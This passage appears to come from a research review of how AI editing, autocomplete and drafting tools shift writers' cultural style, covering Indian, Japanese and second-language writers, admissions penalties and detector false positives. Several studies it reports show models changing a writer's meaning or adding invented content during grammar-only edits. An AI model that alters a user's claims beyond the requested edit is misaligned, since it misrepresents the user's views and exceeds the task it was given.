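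In reranking, the model writes five versions and a program picks the one with the highest value of SPS − 0.3 × IER. A version that scores 0.95 for meaning but removes every marker gets 0.65, so it ranks below one that scores 0.75 for meaning and keeps them all. Reranking reduced erasure by 31%, but some reduction was almost certain because the program selected versions using the same measure the researchers used to judge the result.

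### Personal stories and three newer models

Larger and newer models also change the style of writers who were not chosen for their variety of English. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. When the prompt asked the models to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% ("I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying") and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

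The stories also became more alike, an effect researchers call homogenisation. A program that tried to match each rewritten story to its original by style alone succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time.

Contractions fell most in the oral histories and rose slightly in a set of stories that were already formal. The models thus seem to move texts toward a shared style, and to change a text more the further it is from that style. This could make the same edit more drastic for a Nigerian or Singaporean writer, but van Nuenen did not compare varieties of English.

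Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect size by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. This instruction restored contractions better than it restored first-person pronouns. It could also lead a model to invent a voice. In a story about messaging a stranger online who seemed worried, Claude added "Something inside me shifted", which had no counterpart in the original.

These prompts asked for an improved or rewritten story, which gives a model more freedom than a request to correct grammar. The results show how models change a text when they have that freedom.

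### Changes in meaning and tone

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) examines whether a model's edits also change a writer's argument. The researchers used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

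When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. The models also used 37% to 54% more words with positive associations and 24% to 38% more with negative ones, so the essays became more emotional as well as more formal. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions were smaller and varied in direction.

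Abdulhai and colleagues report that models significantly change a text's meaning even when told to edit only the grammar. In one essay, a student argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but left the conclusion that America was not ready.

The main tests overstate this problem for someone who only asks for a grammar check. Their prompts included the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so following them could mean changing the content. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding measure. With them, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini.

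The name "minimal" edits is also misleading. The prompt for these edits told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, so the models' large changes don't show that they ignore requests for small ones.

Even when edits shift texts only slightly on average, a single edit can change something that matters to the writer. In an essay that opens with a car accident, GPT-5-mini's grammar edit correctly hyphenated "twenty-first". But it also changed the student's statement that self-driving cars "would be electric" to a condition, "if self-driving cars are electric", and added a final sentence about risks and uncertainties. Its general edit changed the slippery road to an icy one and blamed the accident partly on impaired judgment, which the student had not done.

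The researchers also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the US wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 participants, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 had it write much of their essay, and the share of neutral essays in this group was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Those who relied on the model this much felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

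However, participants chose how heavily to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write, in which case their essays would have been more neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

In a third analysis, Abdulhai and colleagues compared human-written reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, with reviews that a detector had classified as AI-generated. The human reviews criticised clarity more than twice as often. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones, a difference of 0.3 points that the abstract describes as a full point. The comparison is weak evidence about editing, because the detector had classified these reviews as generated rather than as edited human drafts.

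### When removing a marker is the right edit

In their baseline prompt, Navneet and colleagues asked for a more professional text, and their collection includes social media posts. A model that removes "lah" from a Singaporean post is arguably following that instruction, as is one that changes "discuss about" when the writer wants standard British or American grammar. Replacing "Respected sir" with "Hello" is harder to defend, since a formal greeting is already professional. All three edits count as losses in the erasure rate.

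Researchers in automatic grammar correction distinguish minimal-edit correction, which fixes clear errors and leaves everything else alone, from fluency correction, which may rewrite a sentence to make it sound more natural. Models tend to overcorrect when the task calls for minimal edits. According to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), standard tests penalize a wrong change more than a missed error.

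They do this by combining precision P, the share of a model's changes that match those of human annotators, with recall R, the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on essays by learners of English. When Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the marker study, was simply asked to fix all errors, its precision was 45% and its recall 47%. Requiring minimal edits and banning paraphrasing raised precision to 56% but cut recall to 28%. The combined score barely changed, from 45.6 to 46.7. A user can therefore get fewer unnecessary changes from this model, but more errors will go uncorrected.

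Stronger models can do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% precision on a separate test set when given an optimised prompt and 15 sentences at a time, compared with about 53% for a plain prompt and single sentences.

A model with perfect precision could still change the Indian English phrase "do the needful" if the annotators considered it an error. *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, says that the right correction depends on the writer's intention, dialect and genre. Changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may suit a British text but would be wrong in an American one. Tests on learners' essays therefore can't establish which features of Indian English a model should leave alone.

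Another proposed remedy has the same limit. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes a method in which a model produces several corrected versions of a text and a program keeps only the edits that enough of them share. This filters out edits the model makes only occasionally. But if the model replaces "do the needful" nearly every time, the program will keep that replacement.

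Researchers could separate wanted from unwanted removals by asking the writers. Indian professionals could name the intended reader of each email and mark which expressions they want to keep and which they want corrected. They would have to do this before seeing any edits, because people may accept a suggestion they would not have chosen themselves. Researchers could then count the wanted expressions that a model removes and the unwanted ones that it leaves.

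Suppose a writer wants to keep "kindly" but correct "discuss about", and a model changes "Kindly discuss about the budget" to "Please discuss the budget". The Identity Erasure Rate is 1 because both markers are gone, but the writer wanted to keep only one of them. The same writer might keep "kindly" for a manager in Delhi and drop it for a client in London. Having American writers mark which of their own office idioms they want to keep would provide the missing comparison.

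Such a study would still have to establish why writers want a marker removed. Some may prefer the standard form, while others may expect an employer to hold "bad English" against them, the kind of exclusion Milroy describes. Removing the marker does what both groups asked, but it helps the second group avoid a penalty rather than improving the email.

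## Experiments with writers who accept AI suggestions and drafts

Writers use autocomplete and drafting tools earlier than editing tools. Autocomplete suggests a phrase mid-sentence, and a drafting tool can produce a whole email before the writer has typed anything. Writers can reject the output of either, so a tool's cultural defaults affect their texts only to the extent that they accept its output. Measuring this effect requires experiments in which some people write with the tool and others without it.

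### Indian and American writers with autocomplete

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. All had lived in their country since birth. Each wrote four texts of at least 50 words in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with autocomplete suggestions.

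When these writers paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. GPT-4o's instructions named the topic but not the writer's country. For Indian writers, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi in the food task and always Christmas in the festival task. In a preliminary check, adding "Give American suggestions" to the instructions made little difference because the suggestions were already Western. The suggestions became Indian once the writer had typed something that pointed to India.

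| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, average per text | 25% | 19% |
| AI reliance (share of the final text from suggestions) | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

The acceptance rates are averages of each text's rate. The overall rate across all 12,015 suggestions is lower, at 12.3%, because writers who keep typing see many more suggestions than those who accept them. Most rejected suggestions were on the screen for less than half a second, so writers may not have read them. AI reliance is more informative because it counts only the suggested characters that remain in the finished text.

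Indian writers relied on the suggestions more, and the difference was statistically significant. This may be due to language rather than culture, because English is a second language for most Indians and earlier research found that non-native speakers use such suggestions more than native speakers do.

### Who saved more time

Suggestions saved Indians 99 seconds per text and Americans 71, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). The times in the table therefore do not show the greater efficiency gains for Americans that the paper's abstract reports.

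The claim depends on another measure, which divides a writer's speed in words per second by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose two people each write 60 words in 150 seconds, or 0.4 words per second. If one accepts two suggestions and the other four, they score 0.2 and 0.1, although they wrote equally fast. The measure also uses the writer's total speed, not the increase over writing without help. Indians were slower without suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion saved them as much time. The researchers limited the comparison to texts with at most seven accepted suggestions, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

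Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4% for Americans. They tested the difference by drawing 100 random samples of each country's texts and treating each sample as new data. With this method, drawing more samples can make almost any difference significant. An ordinary comparison of the 144 Indian and 116 American texts gives a p-value of about 0.5. Indians also accepted more suggestions, so they had more chances to modify one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Indians used autocomplete more, but not that it helped them less.

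### Toward American writing or toward a common style

The researchers measured similarity by comparing the embeddings of texts on the same topic, as Navneet and colleagues did with edits and originals. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 when both groups had them.

The test overstates the statistical significance of this rise because it treats 6,960 pairs as independent observations, although they come from 118 people. Each text by an Indian without suggestions appears in 29 pairs, one for each American without suggestions, so a single unusual text affects 29 scores. The gap of 0.06 may well be real, but its margin of error is larger than the test implies. A sounder test would repeatedly shuffle writers between the groups with and without suggestions, keeping each writer's texts together, and count how often chance produces a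 gap that large.

Because a rise in similarity doesn't show which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues also compared Indians and Americans when only one group used suggestions. Similarity between the groups rose by an effect size of 0.22 when only the Indians used them and 0.12 when only the Americans did, compared with when neither group did. The researchers conclude that suggestions move Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse.

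This is the paper's main evidence that the suggestions pull writing toward a specifically American style, and it is modest. The researchers did not test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance. Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions, which would strengthen a pull in any direction. The suggestions also brought American texts closer to those of unaided Indians, which should not have happened if GPT-4o simply wrote like an American. This suggests a second effect, a pull toward a generic essay that differs from what people in either country write on their own. Texts also became more alike within each country, by about the same amount in both. The unusually neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment were also by Americans.

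The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from a text's embedding whether an Indian or an American had written it. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them, so the suggestions made national differences fainter but did not remove them.

The classifier's accuracy fell much more for the emails to the boss, from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have been right for 36 of the 65 emails written with suggestions, or 55%, so the classifier had learned very little from them. With so few emails, the exact figure is uncertain, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

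The emails contain fewer obvious clues to the writer's culture than a text about a favourite dish, so the result suggests that the AI changed how people phrase a request as well as what they mention. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well" and "request a two-week", and two writers who accept the same formulas will be hard to tell apart. The emails converged, but the result doesn't show that they converged on an American style.

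The researchers offer one more argument that the change goes beyond dishes and names. They gave the classifier only a random subset of the numbers in each embedding, sometimes as few as 12 of 3,072, and its accuracy was still lower for texts written with suggestions. They reason that so few numbers were very unlikely to capture a particular dish. But an embedding spreads information about a text's topic over many numbers, so even a small subset can carry some of it.

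### Whether corrected grammar explains the convergence

Better grammar does not seem to be the main reason AI suggestions made Indian texts more American. Agarwal and colleagues counted grammatical errors with LanguageTool, a program with more than 6,000 rules, and switched off its spelling rules because they flag Indian names. Errors fell by similar amounts in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only for Americans. If grammar were the main cause, errors should have fallen more in the Indian texts.

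The check makes it unlikely that grammar explains the whole effect. But it doesn't cover spelling, and a rule-based program will miss many phrases that are grammatical but unusual in the United States. Some of autocomplete's changes could still be corrections that an Indian writer would have welcomed.

Indians writing without AI suggestions also used fewer different words per text than Americans did, but with suggestions this difference disappeared. Agarwal and colleagues count this as a loss of Indian style, although a teacher might call it an improvement.

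### Diwali, biryani and favourite celebrities

The paper illustrates its results with pairs of texts by Indians on the same subject. In the Diwali text written without AI suggestions, the family worships the goddess Laxmi, lights earthen lamps and sets off crackers over four days of sweets. The text written with suggestions mentions lights, sweets and gifts, and describes "a time filled with happiness and warmth". One unaided writer describes making biryani with nutmeg in the style of Malabar, a region in the south, and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A writer with suggestions praises biryani's "rich flavors and spices" and says that it melts in the mouth.

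Interviews with users of another assistant suggest how such details could get lost. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers showed 19 people replays of their sessions with an inline assistant set up to favour an opinion. The participants described judging and building on its suggestions instead of searching their memory for ideas, so someone who has just read "because of the lights" may never remember the cows.

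However, different people wrote the texts in each pair, and the researchers chose which pairs to print. They did not count how many details the texts contained. Their examples also don't fully support their description. They write that the Diwali texts written with suggestions left out details such as firecrackers, but the one they print mentions lighting diyas (small oil lamps) and bursting fireworks. They also write that the biryani texts written with suggestions lacked regional variations, but the printed one names Hyderabadi biryani. The pairs illustrate a possible loss of detail but don't show how common it is.

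There is also little evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Christmas was the favourite festival of 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without.

The paper reports that the share of Indians who chose to write about an Indian public figure fell from 54% without suggestions to 44% with them, but its own list of choices shows a rise to 64%, or 23 of the 36 writers who had suggestions. The 44% seems to come from counting the 16 different Indian names on that list instead of the people who chose them, since several people chose Shah Rukh Khan or the former president APJ Abdul Kalam. Writers mostly ignored the Western celebrities GPT-4o suggested, and no Indian ended up writing about the first one it suggested.

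### Follow-up experiments with autocomplete

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an Indian model would do better, using 115 Indian writers and the same four tasks. Some writers received suggestions from GPT-4o and others from Sarvam-M, a model that an Indian company had adapted for Indian users. Texts written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to texts by unaided Indians, compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. The difference is tiny, and the analysis treats each person's four texts as independent, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

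Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the festival, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When a writer had chosen India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on the Fourth of July. Telling the model that the writer was Indian made every first suggestion Indian, though the descriptions remained generic ("spices that tell a story").

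*Fluent but Foreign* probably reuses the texts from the earlier experiment, since both have 24 Indians writing without help and 36 writing with GPT-4o. It therefore can't count as independent confirmation of that experiment.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, a different team (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment. They gave 73 Indians and 76 Americans very similar GPT-4o suggestions for two texts each. AI reliance was 0.44 for Indians and 0.18 for Americans. Among writers who were free to use the tool as they liked, it was 0.51 for Indians and 0.22 for Americans. The Indian figure is close to the earlier 0.53, but the American figure is only about half the earlier 0.42. Indians therefore relied on suggestions more than Americans in both experiments, but the gap was larger in the second. All participants had suggestions,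 so the study cannot show whether suggestions make Indian texts more American.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a warning makes people rely less on the tool. Before writing, some participants saw bar charts of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Those who saw only the charts had an average reliance of 0.24, compared with 0.36 for participants who saw none. Two other groups first answered the same questions about themselves, and their reliance was not significantly lower. The texts in these two groups were also more alike than those written without charts.

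The evidence for the successful group is weaker than it looks, because the test treats each person's two texts as independent. Most suggestions were also unrelated to the values in the charts, so if the charts did help, they probably served as a general reminder that the tool has leanings.

### Finished emails for Japanese and American employees

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had all participants write in their own language to remove differences in English skills. The researchers also chose the style of the AI's text instead of leaving it to the model's defaults.

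One study analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, who each wrote three to a supervisor they imagined having known for years. One email asked for three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, one objected to a change in how a project collects data, and one turned down extra work. Everyone wrote the first email without help. For the other two, a "Generate Draft" button produced a complete email that they could edit, submit as it was or ignore.

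Two drafts of a request for leave differed in style. The direct one explains that missing the wedding is "truly not an option", while the deferential one apologises several times and calls the request selfish. The study calls the direct style low-context, meaning that it states its meaning explicitly, and the deferential style high-context, meaning that it relies more on hints and takes more care of the relationship.

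The researchers measured style by counting expressions that hedge a statement or soften a demand, such as "might", "would it be possible to" and "I sincerely apologize", per 100 words. One bilingual coder did the counting, using English translations of the Japanese emails and checking them against the originals. Without help, Japanese employees used significantly more of these expressions than Americans. The table shows how their emails changed when they had a draft.

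| Writers | Draft | Change in softening expressions per 100 words | Share of the email taken from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Direct | −3.70 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | Deferential | +0.23 | 0.90 |
| American | Direct | −0.53 | 0.95 |
| American | Deferential | +4.90 | 0.94 |

Both groups changed most when the draft did not fit their usual style. Sakai and colleagues take this to mean that culturally misaligned drafts influence people more.

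### What follows from keeping most of a draft

The same pattern would appear if everybody submitted the drafts unchanged. Suppose Americans normally use 5 softening expressions per 100 words and Japanese people 9, while the direct draft has 4 and the deferential draft 10. Submitting the direct draft would change an American's rate by −1 and a Japanese writer's by −5, while submitting the deferential draft would change them by +5 and +1. Both drafts influence the writer equally, and the misaligned one produces the larger change only because it is further from the writer's normal rate.

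People in the experiment came close to doing this, since they took between 87% and 95% of their emails from the drafts. The researchers also calculated how the change in a writer's score depends on their score in the unaided email, and the result fits the same explanation. If everyone submitted the draft, each additional expression in the unaided email would lower the change by exactly one, a slope of −1. The actual slope was −0.93. This is weaker evidence than the share of text kept, because an unusually polite first email would tend to be followed by a less polite one even without a draft.

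People kept most of the draft they were given, but a Japanese writer could have done so and still made the direct draft deferential, since restoring a missing apology takes only a few words. Few did so fully. The emails Japanese employees based on the two drafts differed by 3.93 expressions per 100 words, compared with 5.43 for Americans, which suggests that some tried. Japanese employees also kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the deferential one. Sakai and colleagues suggest that being too blunt with a superior has worse social consequences in Japan than being too polite does in the United States. Translating the Japanese emails before scoring them could also have affected the comparison.

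Participants did not send the emails, although a message before submission asked whether they were sure they wanted to send them to their boss. People paid to complete an online task have little reason to polish an email to an imaginary supervisor, and they might edit more if the supervisor were real.

The analysis also includes only people who generated both drafts, but a tool's influence on a population depends partly on how many people use it. Among the Japanese participants, 96.6% generated both, compared with only 64.0% of the Americans, some of whom said that they wanted to use their own words or did not trust AI with delicate matters. If the remaining Americans had written in their usual style, the average change across all the Americans with the deferential draft would have been about 3.1 instead of 4.90. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 Americans with access to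 a model also declined to have it write any of their essay.

Writers don't always experience a change in style as a loss. When asked which draft felt more natural, 49% of the Japanese participants chose the deferential one and 19% the direct one. Among Americans, 30% chose the direct draft and 22% the deferential one, while 40% found both equally natural. The larger change was therefore toward a style that many Americans did not find strange.

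### Short suggestions, whole drafts and what tools write by default

For each type of email, Sakai and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write drafts for three possible scenarios, in response to English and Japanese prompts. They then picked the scenario with the widest gap between its most and least deferential drafts and used those two drafts. This is a sensible way to test whether people follow a draft at all, but it produces larger changes than ordinary drafts would.

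The 54 candidate drafts give a better idea of ordinary use. Drafts from English prompts averaged 7.75 softening expressions per 100 words, and drafts from Japanese prompts averaged 10.48. All three deferential drafts in the experiment came from Japanese prompts, and all three direct ones came from English prompts. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese would therefore usually get something closer to the deferential version, which hardly changed Japanese participants' style. The drop of 3.70 is an effect that a badly matched draft can have, so it doesn't show how current tools typically affect Japanese email.

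Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o with its defaults and found that Indian texts came closer to American ones, though some of this was a shift toward a common style. Sakai and colleagues chose the style of the drafts and found that people's emails moved toward it, even when that made an American sound Japanese. Together, these two main experiments suggest that the tool's defaults determine the direction of the change, while its size depends on how much of the tool's text people keep. The risk may be greatest for people who share a language with a more dominant group. A prompt in Japanese indicates which style to use, but an Indian professional who asks for an email in English may get the same draft as an American.

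The form of the help also affects how much AI text writers use. People took about half of their text or less from short suggestions but about nine-tenths from finished drafts. This comparison is rough because the studies had different participants and tasks, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern within a single study. Writers' texts resembled the AI's most when the AI gave them a complete answer instead of an outline. The similarity increased in words, structure and sentiment, but there was no consistent effect on overall meaning.

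Heavy use of AI suggestions does not by itself show cultural loss, because a writer who accepts many suitable suggestions may lose less than one who accepts a few unsuitable ones. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers took 28% to 30% of their final drafts from short AI suggestions. When the suggestions matched their own style, they used about five percentage points more and felt more ownership of the text.

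### Evidence from published papers

None of these experiments followed people for longer than a single session or had them write without help afterwards. They show what happens to a text while the tool is in use, but not whether people pick up the tool's style. Sakai and colleagues call for studies that track writers before, during and after a period of using such tools.

*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) examines real use over several years by comparing AI-assisted research papers from outside the United States with other foreign papers from the same year and journal. After the release of ChatGPT, the assisted papers became more similar to US scientific writing than the others did. The shift was 0.5% in engineering and technology, 0.4% in the physical and life sciences, and 0.2% in the social sciences. There was no such trend before ChatGPT, so a gradual change already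 under way is an unlikely explanation.

The shifts are small, and scientists who use AI may differ in other ways from those publishing in the same journal who don't. American scientists use the same tools, so the US papers used for comparison are changing too. If those papers now sound more like ChatGPT, an AI-assisted paper from Brazil or South Korea can become more similar to them without becoming more American. Comparing the non-US papers with US papers from before ChatGPT would help separate a shift toward American English from a shift toward the English of language models.

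## Gains, penalties and preferences of multilingual and minority writers

AI help can save time and make a better impression for people who write in a second language or a stigmatised variety. It can also make readers suspicious, and the text it produces is often in a variety that is not the writer's own. Even so, a researcher in São Paulo may gladly accept slightly more American prose to finish a paper sooner.

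### More papers from second-language researchers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more researchers write once they use AI. Their *Science* paper, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and looked for the same shift in word frequencies in newer ones. They counted a researcher as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract showed this shift.

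After adopting AI, researchers posted 36% more papers than similar researchers who had not adopted it in an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in a biology archive and 60% more in SSRN, a social science archive. The study used names and institutions to estimate who was a native English speaker. In SSRN, output rose by 88.9% for people with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 46.2% for people with white names at institutions in English-speaking countries. In the physics, mathematics and computer science archive, the figures were 43.0% and 23.7%.

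Some of this increase may have happened without AI, because people may turn to a chatbot when they have several papers to finish. That would inflate the figures for everybody, but it would explain the difference between the groups only if it happened more often in Asia. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) also links greater AI use to a modest narrowing of the gap in output between English-speaking and other countries.

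Researchers who post more papers don't necessarily get more accepted. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to reach a journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished prose is losing its value as a sign of careful work, and they warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. This is only a prediction, but such a shift would hurt many of the researchers whose output grew most. The analysis compares papers, not the same authors before and after they adopted AI, so it can't show whether second-language researchers now get more work accepted.

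### Better essays and lower admission rates

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, along with the admission decisions. Each application included five essays, and from 2023 the program explicitly banned AI. In 2025 the detector GPTZero classified at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones.

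Application essays improved after the release of ChatGPT, especially those by international applicants. Most of the improvement was in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in content. A language model scored the essays and may have favoured AI prose, but its scores correlated fairly well with those of admissions officers (0.70).

The improvement did not lead to more offers. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. The gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay after the researchers adjusted for several hundred characteristics such as grades and test scores, so most of it came from differences between applicants. AI users had 2.32 such essays on average, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points. The total was about 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for essay quality. Unmeasured differences between applicants may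 explain part of the remaining penalty. The estimates also combine all applicants, so they do not show whether international applicants faced a larger penalty.

The program did not use a detector, so any penalty for AI use could only come from the officers' own suspicions. In a separate test, five officers judged a mix of essays, about half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. GPTZero classified 67.8% of the essays they suspected as AI-written, so about a third of their suspicions were probably wrong. The officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality, while actual AI authorship made no significant difference. An applicant who writes every word but sounds like a chatbot could therefore face the same penalty. Teachers may respond differently when grading coursework, since they may know a student's earlier work and also mark knowledge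 of the subject.

### What readers infer about the writer

Readers respond quite differently when they have no reason to suspect AI. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 adults in Britain wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's paragraph, bullet points or only a rating of agreement, and the writer could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing AI was involved.

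AI help made writers seem clearer, more confident and more extreme in their opinions. It also multiplied the odds that readers took the writer for a native speaker by 4.1, the odds that they guessed a higher level of education by 5.3, and the odds that they guessed a higher income by 4.4. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in probability. If half of readers would otherwise have taken someone for a native speaker, AI help would raise that share to about 80%, but it would raise a share of 90% only to about 97%.

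The participants were a cross-section of British adults, not second-language writers, so the study doesn't measure how far readers' impressions of a Nigerian or Korean author would shift. The changes were larger for people whose own paragraphs made a weaker impression, which suggests that less fluent writers might gain more. Ratings moved by about 5 points on the 100-point scales when the model rewrote a full paragraph, compared with 10.5 when it had only a rating of agreement to work from.

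*Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) found a similar change in apparent background in admissions essays. The researchers trained a classifier on real essays, about half of them by applicants whose parents had attended college. The classifier attributed between 74% and 90% of the essays written by various older models to this group.

In a game with real money, Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence and let them entrust any part of it to a paragraph's author. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to authors who had AI help. The admissions officers, by contrast, marked down essays they thought a machine had written. AI polish seems to help a writer as long as the reader believes it is the writer's own. An experiment cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) likewise found that the label on a passage affected people's judgments more than the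 text did.

### How detectors turn predictability into suspicion

Many detectors start from perplexity, the measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(word | words before it) ).

If a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sentence's perplexity is about 2.8. Replacing the last two words with rarer ones that have a probability of 0.05 each raises the perplexity to about 6.3. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so a simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

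People who learned English as a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more set phrases, which lowers the perplexity of their writing. A perplexity-based detector measures how typical the wording is, so it cannot distinguish a machine's text from a careful learner's.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, the detector GPTZero considers both perplexity and burstiness, meaning how much the predictability varies within a text. Its competitor Pangram uses a classifier rather than perplexity, trained on human and AI texts with extra training on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained classifiers still depend largely on how typical the wording is, and that developers therefore can't train the bias away without weakening detection.

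### False alarms since 2023

The best-known evidence of bias is now mainly of historical interest. Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* (2023) reports that Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

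*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that Liang and colleagues also changed the wording of the essays. When they asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though a chatbot had now edited them. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more. This is good evidence that word choice caused many of the false alarms.

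The comparison between native and non-native writers is weaker, because their essays differed in more than the writers' first language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a report by Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities. Turnitin reported that its false alarms differed significantly between the two groups only in texts under 300 words. The company has an interest in that result, but length is a plausible cause of the difference. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that such studies usually look for unequal treatment based on who the writers are, although the conditions in which they write may also matter.

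Three later studies indicate how much false-positive rates vary. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used academic manuscripts that second-language authors had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested 1,992 human passages from six genres, including news, novels and résumés. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages by well-known bloggers, scientists and fiction writers.

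| Test | Human texts | Detectors | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays | seven from 2023 | 61.3% on average |
| Park and colleagues | second-language manuscripts, 2018–2022 | 13 publicly available | 0.0% to 100% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | RoBERTa, an older open model | 31% to 78%, by genre |
| Jabarian and Imas | the same passages | GPTZero, Originality.ai, Pangram | 0% to 2.4%, by genre |
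| Epoch AI | 495 passages | GPTZero and Pangram | 0% |
| Epoch AI | the same passages | Originality.ai | 4% |

Good commercial detectors now make few mistakes on these texts, but the tests that show this did not examine second-language writers separately. Jabarian and Imas also set each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which makes the error rates look lower. Even if a detector made no errors on 495 passages, its true error rate could still be around 0.6%, and perhaps higher because each author contributed five passages.

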